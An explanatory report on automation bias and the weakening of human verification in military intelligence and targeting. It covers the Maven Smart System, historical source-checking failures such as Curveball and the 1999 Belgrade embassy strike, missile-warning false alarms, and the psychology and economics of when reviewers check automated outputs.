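# Automation bias and the loss of human verification in military intelligence and decision support

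## What automation bias and verification mean in military intelligence

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In military intelligence, it concerns the analysts who turn reports and images into assessments, the targeting staff who turn assessments into proposed strikes, and the commanders who approve them. All of them now work with decision-support systems, software that collects, ranks or interprets information and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Part of that person's job is to catch the software's mistakes. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a case in which nobody caught a mistake early enough. During the war with Iran, US forces began acting on a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for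 a nuclear weapons programme.

### Bias, complacency and aversion

Definitions of automation bias differ slightly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a survey experiment with West Point cadets, defines it as a tendency to "over-rely" on automation. Applying that definition requires first judging how much reliance the tool deserves. It is easier to define the bias as a failure to search for other evidence, because a reviewer can check whether an analyst opened the underlying imagery. Under this second definition, an analyst can show the bias and still be right if the tool was right. The bias does damage only when the tool is wrong, and the damage takes two forms.

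A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of the US Army's Patriot air defence system. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, which killed three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, an operator confirmed the engagement of a track that the system had wrongly identified. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. An analyst makes one if she looks at drone video only where a detector has drawn a box and misses a missile launcher that the detector left unmarked. Omission errors are probably harder to document, because an unmarked launcher does not appear in any log.

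Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how one Army corps developed its targeting software, describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. A unit that kept spot-checking the algorithm only as often as it had in good weather would have been complacent.

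Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. The paper on West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues uses the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, as its military example, and says the crew rejected a correct output from the ship's Aegis combat system. An earlier brief by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita gives a different account. It says the system showed the aircraft climbing while the crew reported it descending, and that they "did not seem to recognize the information". The case fits the definition only if the crew knew what the system showed, because misreading a display under stress is not the same as rejecting its advice.

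Automation bias and aversion to automation are not two ends of one scale. As the West Point paper points out, someone with strong automation bias cannot also be averse to automation, but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse. She may trust the tool as far as its record justifies.

### What counts as verification

Verification means testing a claim against evidence that the claim is not based on. Suppose a chatbot's summary of an intercepted phone call places an air defence radar at a certain crossroads. Rereading the summary can show whether it is clear and consistent, but not whether the location is correct. Asking the same chatbot to confirm the location is little better, because the answer comes from the same model and the same input.

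Reading the transcript of the call checks only whether the summary reports the call correctly. It will expose a location that the chatbot made up, but not a lying caller or a translator who confused two villages, because the claim about the radar still rests on the call. To verify the claim itself, the analyst needs an independent source, such as a recent satellite photograph of the crossroads or a recording of the radar's emissions. A source is independent if its errors do not have the same origin as those of the source it is used to check.

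Suppose two sources are each wrong one time in ten. If they are independent, both are wrong one time in a hundred. If the second merely copied the first, both are wrong one time in ten, although the file appears to hold two confirmations. Intelligence services call this circular reporting, in which one original report returns through several channels and readers count it as several. The defence against it is provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what was done to it. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* cites intelligence experts who told CNN that the United States has no single set of standards for verifying what AI tools generate.

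### From raw report to decision

The path from intelligence to a strike begins with a raw item, such as an image, an intercept or an informant's account. An analyst works out what it shows, compares it with other items and writes a finished intelligence report, which other people can use without seeing the raw material. Targeting staff take an object or a place from such reports and propose it as a target, with coordinates and a reason for striking it. The proposal then goes through target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind it is accurate, and target validation, which checks that the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If it is approved, a unit fires and analysts assess the damage. Their assessment may start the sequence again.

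Each person on this path usually receives a shorter version of what the previous one had. By the time a proposal reaches the commander, an analyst's "probably a command post" can have become a name and a set of coordinates. Anyone checking the proposal late in the path therefore needs access to the earlier, fuller versions and time to review them.

Software now performs five tasks in military intelligence and decision support. It searches for the few images worth a person's attention. It fuses radar tracks, video and intercepts on one map. It identifies objects by attaching a label such as "vehicle" to a patch of pixels. It ranks targets and the weapons that could hit them. It also drafts reports. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst behind the report on the ship used AI a second time to put the findings into the standard format of an official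 report.

Human review was also incomplete before AI tools. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's imagery. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to its forces, estimates that about 3 percent of time once went to analysis and the other 97 percent to assembling the data. If those proportions are even roughly right, software that gathers the data could leave people more time to verify it, though commanders might use that time to work through more targets instead.

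### The Maven Smart System

The main current example is the Maven Smart System, which combines most of these functions in one product. The data company Palantir builds the system, which came out of Project Maven, a program the Pentagon founded in 2017. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that the system would have roughly 80,000 users a year later. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense wrote that the system would become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

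US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version from 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the figure has since risen considerably. The inputs include satellite and drone imagery, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026), a Hungarian news report, also lists intelligence reports. This matters for verification because a finished report already contains somebody's interpretation, but it can look like raw sensor data when it appears on the map beside a radar track.

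The user sees a single map-based display in place of eight or nine separate systems. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box round each. Language-model tools answer questions in plain English and work on documents users upload. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

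People give approval at several points. An analyst confirms or rejects the label on a detected object. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user then selects a target, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could reach it by time, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. In the version in Probasco's study, the request goes to the chain of command for approval. According to Infostart, Palantir says the selection and approval of targets stay under human control in every case. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish what the person looks at before approving. An analyst can confirm that a boxed object is a truck by glancing at the image, but finding out whose truck it is takes other evidence, and the approval may end in the same click whether or not anyone has looked for that evidence. CSIS asserts that Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment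 quality", but it gives figures only for the speed.

The best-known of these figures comes from Probasco, who wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of Operation Iraqi Freedom's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. CSIS quotes the passage and Kahn and colleagues cite it in the West Point paper, so neither is independent evidence for the claim. Kahn and colleagues also write of a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but the passage compares staff numbers, not time.

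That source is respectable but limited. Probasco's team interviewed unnamed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and attended one development exercise. The corps showed what it could do in its Scarlet Dragon exercises, which range from simulations to live fire at practice targets. General John Cogbill of the corps, quoted in MeriTalk (2024), said their original purpose was to take in data, run AI on it to find potential targets, and "digitally pass those targets to a shooter". Probasco leaves out details of the system because it is in operational use, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what "performance" covers, though it seems to mean pace and volume. Nobody has published how many bad targets either cell let through, or how many of the 2,000 did any checking.

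Probasco writes that Army leaders hope to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026.

### Three reasons why an error passes a reviewer

Requiring a person to approve an output does not ensure that the person checks it. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that the requirement creates a "false sense of security". A wrong output can get past a reviewer for three quite different reasons, and the field cases in later sections can be grouped by reason.

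Automation bias in the strict sense occurs only when a person has the time, permission and independent evidence to check a tool's output but accepts it without checking. Even then, one needs grounds for thinking that the tool caused the lapse, since tired people also approve colleagues' work without checking it. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, warns of this danger when she says that approving targets could become "a mere formality".

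In other cases, orders or lack of time prevented the check. Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and warned that the time for a decision against ballistic missiles is "very limited". An operator who obeys such guidance is following doctrine, whether or not he is inclined to trust the machine. The West Point paper makes the same exception, treating overreliance as human error unless procedures tell operators to carry out recommendations without critical thought. Kahn and colleagues, in the 2024 brief, use the term more broadly and count doctrine and training among the sources of automation bias, because rote drills had taught Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Their broader usage has some merit, since a drilled habit can persist even when a check is possible. This makes the Patriot deaths a less clear example of commission error than they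 first appear. The narrower usage still has a practical advantage, because it separates operators who neglect to look, whom a better screen may help, from those whose orders leave no time to look, whom it will not.

Such an order can be right. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. Thin staffing is harder to defend. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

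The remaining explanation is that the check used data with the same error. The reviewer compares the output with the record it came from, or with a copy of that record. This shared-source error survives several reviews because every reviewer consults the same faulty record. The strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, may be an example. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had built its coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Inquiries then focused on whether a human had verified the target. Confirming that would settle little without knowing what the person had compared the target with. Klare names the outdated maps as the most likely cause, then turns to warnings that "automation bias" will bring more such tragedies, using the term for reliance on AI in general. An error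 that a diligent reviewer makes because a map is outdated is not evidence of automation bias, and a staff of 2,000 could have made it as easily as a staff of 20.

An investigator can classify a case by asking, in order, whether evidence of a different origin was available to the reviewer, whether he had the time and permission to consult it, and whether he did. The first "no" explains the error. If all three answers are "yes", the remaining explanation is ordinary misjudgement of good evidence, which is how the 2024 brief describes the Vincennes. Small facts can change the answers. If the reviewer could have opened a current photograph of the school and had a minute to do so, he can no longer be excused for relying on the outdated map. Public accounts often lack such facts, so some cases will remain unclassified.

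## How armies and intelligence services checked sources before AI

Long before software could summarise intercepts or detect trucks in images, armies and intelligence services had written rules for grading a source, finding a second one and reviewing a target. Most of these rules are still in force, and some apply to AI-assisted work. The rules are much easier to find than evidence of how often people followed them.

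### Grading the source and the information separately

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a two-character grade for raw reports during the Second World War. NATO later adopted it, so it is known as both the Admiralty code and the NATO system. A letter gives the reliability of the source and a number gives the credibility of the information. Later NATO doctrine has replaced the standardisation agreement of January 2003 but kept its two scales. The agreement, which Dragos reproduced on a working group's forum, defines the grades as follows:

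| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in the particular case | 2 | Probably true: independence not guaranteed, but earlier reports make it likely |
| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: does not conflict with the target's known behaviour |
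| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or known behaviour |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

The letter rates the source's track record, and the number rates a single piece of information. Under the agreement, analysts are to judge the two independently, because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true.

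Only grade 1 requires the analyst to be able to state "with certainty" that the new item has a different origin from the information already on file. For grade 2, the quantity and quality of earlier reports are enough, even if nobody can guarantee that they are independent, so a story can get a 2 by being repeated widely enough. Grades 3 to 5 mostly measure how well an item fits what the service already believes, so a true report that an enemy has done something unprecedented would score badly.

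Suppose a delivery driver tells an army's intelligence team that three missile launchers are parked in an orchard. He has usually been right before, so the analyst rates him B. Earlier reports placed the same missile battery in the district, but she can't establish where they all came from, so she rates the information 2 and files the report as B2.

A week later an allied service passes on a report from "a local resident" who has seen launchers in the same orchard. The ally grades its source C. If the resident and the driver are two people who each saw the launchers, the new report is a C1 and the analyst can raise the driver's to B1. Anyone who opens the file will then read that other sources have confirmed the launchers.

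Before changing the grade, the analyst asks the ally how its source came to be near the orchard. He makes deliveries there. The resident and the driver are the same man, and he has been selling to both services. His second report shows that his story is consistent, but it adds no evidence about the launchers, so the information stays at 2. Even the 2 depends on the earlier reports of the battery. If those also came from him, the grade should drop to 3 or, if nothing else is known about the battery, to 6. His reliability letter should also be reviewed, because the two services graded him differently and neither knew he was selling to the other. To raise the information to 1, the analyst needs evidence he could not have influenced, such as a satellite photograph of the orchard.

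She caught the duplicate only because the ally answered her question. Services often refuse to answer such questions because an informant whose identity leaks may be killed. But the source's identity is what an analyst most needs to know to detect circular reporting.

### How consistently people used the grades

The few studies of the code in use are old and not encouraging. Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that graders mostly chose matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. Miron and colleagues suggested in 1978 that graders were using the source's reliability as a cue to the information's credibility. If so, the second character added little to the first. Irwin and Mandel (2019) describe B2 as a comfortable choice because it lets the grader rate the source well without looking gullible.

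Readers of the grades were inconsistent too. Samet (1975) gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw reports about two camps, graded for example A3 and C1, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they assigned a probability to each grade. A captain who preferred A3 to C1 in the first task should have given A3 the higher probability in the second. In about a third of cases, the answers conflicted or the two probabilities were equal, and most captains contradicted themselves at least once.

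These exercises used only the codes, and an officer who knows the sources may do better. There is no public count of how often officers in the field graded reports at all, or how often they checked that a report graded "1" had a second origin.

### Curveball

A well-documented failure of source checking involved an Iraqi engineer whom US intelligence called Curveball. He sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated nearly 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American agencies, asserted that Iraq had such laboratories. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in 2005 that the claim rested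 almost entirely on Curveball and that he had made it up.

Each service could check something different. The Germans could question him but could not visit the Iraqi sites. The commission found that the DIA officers who circulated his reports did not try to establish whether he was truthful because they saw their role as passing on information from another service's source. CIA analysts had no direct access to him, but they had satellite photographs. At one site, the photographs showed a wall where he had said vehicles drove through, and analysts attributed it to Iraqi deception. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases*, a US Army officer's monograph, Marlin (2018) quotes the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, who blamed most major intelligence failures on analysts who discount or misread evidence that does not fit their expectations.

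Curveball also appeared to have corroboration. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four human sources had described the mobile laboratories. One of the other three was a defector whom the DIA had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier, but the estimate and the speech both still used his information.

The only US intelligence official who met Curveball before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 doubted him. When the official raised his doubts with the CIA, the deputy chief of its Iraqi task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The deputy chief added that they owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning" if the official honestly had reservations. The Senate Intelligence Committee discovered this exchange, which Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman recount in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*.

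Mark Phythian and Richard Immerman, cited by Marcoci and colleagues, conclude that politics inside the agencies did more damage than analysts' errors of method. The reply supports them, since someone had checked and a superior thought the result would not matter. Their conclusion does not explain the previous two years, when nearly 100 reports from one unverified source circulated before any decision to go to war. For most of that time, Americans could not verify his claims because the Germans would not let them question him. By late 2002 the CIA had contrary evidence and could have acted on it.

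### What the American directives require

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that called for common standards of analysis and created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The office issued the standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and rewrote them in 2015. The director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

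ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", the working methods of analysts. Three of these bear directly on verification, requiring analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, separate the intelligence from their own assumptions, and assess plausible alternative explanations. Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. They may state their level of confidence in a judgement, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood.

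Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote wherever a judgement depends on a source, and directs them to cite the most original source that contains the information in usable form. The endnote names the originator or, for an allied service, its country. A source descriptor covers details such as the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the possibility of deception. The Federation of American Scientists also lists a supplementary standard from December 2024 on citing publicly and commercially available information.

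If the 2002 estimate had included such endnotes, readers could have seen that many of its reports on the laboratories came from one foreign service. That would have made it harder to mistake each report for the account of a separate witness, although the notes could not have shown that Curveball was lying.

Neither directive requires a second source. Directive 206 only "strongly" encourages the source summary statement, in which analysts are asked to explain which sources meaningfully corroborate one another. The directive also covers only the types of product that agencies have designated for it. In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, analysts may send out a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sourcing within 30 days. Reissuing the product completes the record but does not help a commander who has to decide the same night.

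Each agency must review its own products against the standards and train its analysts in them every year. ODNI runs a further review and reports to Congress. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict these reviews are. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale ODNI uses to score products is reliable, valid or efficient, and notes that the document describing it does not appear to be public.

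Marcoci and colleagues ran what they call the first empirical test of the standards. They took written answers to invented reasoning problems that experts had already judged, and had other evaluators score the answers against the directive's criteria. Agreement among the evaluators was at least "fair" in the technical sense, and even novices' scores correlated at least moderately with the experts' judgements. A little training improved both results substantially, but the results depended on how the researchers combined the separate scores into a total. Unlike real intelligence, the problems contained all the information needed to solve them, and the study did not examine whether reports with better scores were more often right.

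### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Targeting staff work from finished intelligence and can repeat its errors without noticing them. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target, believing the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, which was actually a few hundred metres away.

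George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. The officers who developed the target had the procurement agency's correct street address but not its coordinates. One of them estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, a technique suited to cross-country navigation but not to aiming a bomb. The estimated position was that of the embassy.

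The reviews that followed should have caught this. Military staff look up every proposed target in databases of protected buildings, including embassies. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but several American databases still listed it at the old address across town, so reviewers who searched any of them near the new coordinates found no embassy. Satellite photographs did not help, because the building had no flag or marking that an analyst could recognise from above. The outdated target record behind the 2026 strike in Minab may have caused the same kind of shared-source error.

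Some American officials had information that could have revealed the error. American diplomats had visited the new embassy, but the reviewers did not ask them. Tenet also described an intelligence officer who had seen other information that put the procurement agency a block away. The officer telephoned colleagues in the days before the strike to question the location, but nobody took the target off the list. His evidence was independent and correct, but it reached the targeting staff as an informal doubt about a target that had passed the formal review.

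### Which targeting checks are mandatory

A later American manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), formally provides for such an objection. The manual became public that November. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, points out its bold-type warning that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies.

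A proposed target starts as a nomination. Staff record the target's location, function and significance in an electronic folder, and a separate quality-control review checks that the folder meets the standard. The target then becomes a candidate, ready for vetting.

In vetting, the command sends the folder to the intelligence agencies. The standard list is the CIA, the DIA, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles maps and imagery. They examine nine elements, including identification, location, function and sourcing. Each agency votes to concur, concur with comments, not concur or abstain, and must give its reasons if it does not concur. An agency must abstain if it has no expertise on the target type or no intelligence of its own to check the target against. This rule is a sensible protection against circular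 reporting, because it stops an agency that has only read another's report from counting as a second confirmation.

After vetting, an authorised officer, usually a general or admiral, validates the candidate with a lawyer's advice. No candidate becomes a target without validation, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff let commanders forgo vetting. They only advise against doing so, although they write that the importance of vetting "cannot be overstated".

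Two years later, the joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), was less strict. It calls vetting "an optional process" for targets that the commander considers at high risk of misidentification or of having both civilian and military uses. It explains that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take resources from the riskiest cases. But the commander has to recognise a risky target beforehand, and in Belgrade nothing in the databases would have marked the building as one. The commander also does not have to follow the agencies' answers.

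The 2016 standards allow ten working days for routine vetting and 48 hours for an expedited request, with about 20 targets in a session. At that rate, the more than 1,000 targets of the first day of the Iran war would have filled about 50 sessions. Many of those targets probably did not need new vetting sessions. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said that Central Command keeps target lists the military has built up over decades.

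Target lists can also go out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to monitor listed targets continually, but to vet a target again only if someone has observed a significant change in what it does. Each command also sets a date after which the supporting intelligence is too old, and a target past that date must be vetted and validated again before it can return to the list. Both safeguards work only if staff keep the lists up to date. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. This may not have broken any rule, since commands choose their own cut-off, but it shows that having a cut-off does not ensure the data is recent.

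### Two kinds of sensor in missile warning

Missile warning has a stricter requirement for independence. In American practice, officers are expected to treat an attack as real only after two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles have detected it, a rule called dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Radars on the ground detect the missile itself, but only once it has risen above their horizon. Sunlight can cause a false alarm in an infrared detector, and the rising moon once caused one in a radar in Greenland, but a single natural cause is unlikely to affect both kinds of sensor at the same moment.

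The rule protects against a bad sensor, but in 1979 and 1980 the faults were in the computers that collected and displayed the readings. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. A simulated attack can include satellite and radar readings that agree perfectly, so studying the screens longer would not have revealed the error. Officers contacted the sensor sites directly, and the crews there had detected no missiles. It took about six minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and fighter aircraft had taken off by then.

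On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty staff called NORAD, whose own systems showed no attack, and again the sensors had detected nothing. The numbers on the displays also changed in a way that made no military sense. When the alarm recurred three days later, engineers traced it to a faulty chip in a communications computer, which was putting false missile counts into messages that should have contained zeros.

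Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on the alerts in October 1980, and the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, followed with *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981). The senators' report gives rare figures on how often people carried out such checks. In the eighteen months to June 1980, warning officers held 3,703 routine conferences to assess sensor data, and on 147 occasions they had to consider whether the data might indicate an attack. By the time the serious alarms came, these officers had a lot of practice at finding that a warning was wrong, and they had working telephones and a second group of people to ask.

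On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Colleagues watching the satellite's optical picture could not see any missiles, but that did not rule them out. Ground radar could have settled the question, but not for several minutes, because any missiles would still have been below its horizon. Petrov reported a false alarm before the radar could have detected anything.

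Petrov told the Washington Post in 1999 that he judged the alarm false because nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and because he did not trust the new system. He thought he had about an even chance of being right. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Most of what is publicly known comes from Petrov and his superior, General Yury Votintsev, rather than from a published inquiry.

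Petrov did correct a machine, and people often cite him as proof that human judgement can do so, but he judged the alarm against his general beliefs about American strategy and Soviet engineering. The independent evidence came afterwards, when the radars detected no missiles. An officer with the same doubts would have made the same report if the five missiles had been real. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 are better examples of verification because they called the sensor sites and would have received a different answer if the attack had been real.

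### Older practice and AI-assisted practice compared

These procedures remain in place, but armies and intelligence services have added new tools to them. The table compares the older procedures with the newer tools, using the Maven Smart System as the main example of the latter.

| | Before AI tools | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Analysts, then agencies if the commander asks for vetting, then a validating officer with a lawyer | The same offices on paper, but software often makes the first selection and fewer people may handle the rest |
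| Independence of sources | Necessary for a grade of 1 and in missile warning; otherwise a matter of judgement | Many feeds on one map, some of which may go back to the same record |
| Visible provenance | Endnotes to the most original source, though often without the informant's identity | Varies by tool; reportedly no single American standard for verifying AI output |
| Time per item | Up to ten working days for about 20 targets, or 48 hours if expedited | An Army ambition of a thousand decisions an hour, or 72 seconds each for a staff of 20 |
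| Who answers for the result | The commander, whatever the agencies advised | Still the commander |

The figures for time make the contrast look larger than it is. The ten days are an agency's deadline for replying, not the time anyone spends looking at a target, and the thousand decisions an hour are a goal that includes decisions to dismiss targets. Some of the older timetable has also survived. Albergotti writes that people would have reviewed targets in Iran in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Analysts did not have plenty of time before AI, either. Marlin quotes John Gannon, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, who wrote in 2008 that technology had made analysts more efficient, their customers more demanding and "the workload heavier".

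Software could track provenance better than the older practice did. A program can link every sentence to the report behind it, and can compare a target with recent photographs and public listings as often as needed. Albergotti argues that a simple internet search could have prevented the strike in Iran. But the same program can also combine ten reports into one fluent paragraph without showing that eight of them came from the same person. The older rules at least required analysts to write endnotes, which a reader who doubted a claim could use to trace it to its source.

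Formal responsibility has changed least. *JP 3-60* states that agencies vet a target to inform the commander about the risk, not to share it. In practice, people at lower levels have sometimes been blamed. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer over the Belgrade bombing and disciplined six others. It could identify them because named people had chosen the target, worked out its position and passed it on.

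## Why people check less when a machine seems to have checked

Suppose an analyst searches every satellite photograph she receives for missile launchers. Then her unit installs a detector, a program that draws a box around anything it classifies as a launcher. She can still enlarge any photograph, but after a few weeks she enlarges only those with boxes, and she confirms most of the boxes at a glance. Psychologists have proposed several reasons for this kind of change, and economists point out that some of it may be sensible. Anyone who wants to reverse it needs to know the reason, because a faster screen may help an analyst who is saving effort but not one who thinks the detector is more accurate than she is.

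### Effort, authority, shared work and attention

People avoid mental work when they can. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a critique of how designers build AI interfaces, uses the psychologists' term "cognitive miser" for this habit. The analyst can accept the box without effort, but to check it she has to enlarge the image, compare it with last month's and open the log of radar emissions. If effort stops her from checking, she should check more when the log opens with one click and less at the end of a long shift. It should make no difference whether the box came from software or a colleague, since both save her the same work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to managing AI programs that write software, cites research that supports part of this. Participants engaged more in checking AI answers when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were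 more obvious.

She may instead believe that the machine is better than she is. A one-click log will not help much then, because she expects to learn nothing from a second look. If she does look and disagrees with the box, she will assume she is wrong. Telling her how often the detector fails in haze should help, and so should letting her see it fail. An experimenter could separate this explanation from the previous one by showing people the same box and saying that either software or a trainee drew it. Only a belief in the machine's ability predicts that they will check the trainee's work more.

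Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, provide evidence against a general tendency to defer to machines. In their online experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an AI model's estimate of the probability. When the model was confident, participants made less effort but still gave its estimate too little weight, and they would have been right more often if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to participants' overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. The drop in effort made that information only slightly less precise. The result is a weak guide to a targeting cell, because the participants were members of the public checking facts and the AI's stated probabilities matched how often it was right.

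A third explanation comes from research on groups. People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, which psychologists call social loafing. An analyst who treats the detector as a teammate may leave part of the search to it, just as she might with a human second reader. If this is right, effort should fall further as the number of reviewers grows, and recover when a record shows who checked what. The explanation also applies along the whole path to a strike. Even if nobody is tired or impressed by software, the analyst may expect the targeting staff to catch her mistakes while they assume that she has already checked.

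*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) gives the most detailed account. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, but the paper's model attributes both to where people direct their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot watch everything, so when an automated task goes well, she turns to the others. Usually nothing seems to go wrong, either because the tool was right or because nobody noticed its error. She then becomes even less inclined to check the raw data. Noticing a failure can break this cycle, at least for a while. Her temperament, her workload and the tool's reliability all affect how fast the cycle develops.

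According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, so an analyst with a single screen and nothing else to do should show little of it. Their model also allows for a lapse that the other explanations do not readily predict, in which a person looks at the raw data without taking them in. For example, an analyst might enlarge a photograph of a fuel truck and see the launcher that the box led her to expect. Computer logs are a convenient way to test whether people seek other evidence, but they would miss this kind of lapse because they would show only that she opened the image.

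More than one of these explanations may apply to the same analyst on the same day. None of them shows that she was wrong to check less. Judging that requires knowing how much time and effort a check takes and what it is likely to find.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule is to check when p × L > c, where p is the person's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong output gets through, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a wrong launcher position wastes 20 hours of drone flights and staff work, and checking a position takes half an hour. The analyst should then check if she believes the detector is wrong more than 2.5 percent of the time. At 5 percent, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 20 = 1 hour, which is more than the half hour a check takes. At 0.5 percent, the expected loss is only 0.1 hours, or six minutes, so the check is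 not worth doing.

The rule assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only a share d of the errors, the condition becomes p × d × L > c. A check against the database that the detector itself relied on might find only a tenth of the errors, in which case the analyst should not run it until she believes a quarter of the outputs are wrong. Skipping such a check is not lazy, because she has no independent source to check against.

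The effort of checking, c, also varies with the depth of the check. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a quick look finds the obvious errors, while deeper verification means redoing the work, comparing it with outside sources or consulting an expert. Each further step takes more effort and finds fewer errors. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns regulated firms, concludes that a tool pays for itself where checking an answer costs much less than producing it, but not where checking costs nearly as much as deciding. A reviewer can quickly check a ship's name read from a photograph, but properly checking a judgement that a house is a command post means repeating most of the original analysis. A command that expects large time savings on such judgements may get them only if its reviewers skip that work.

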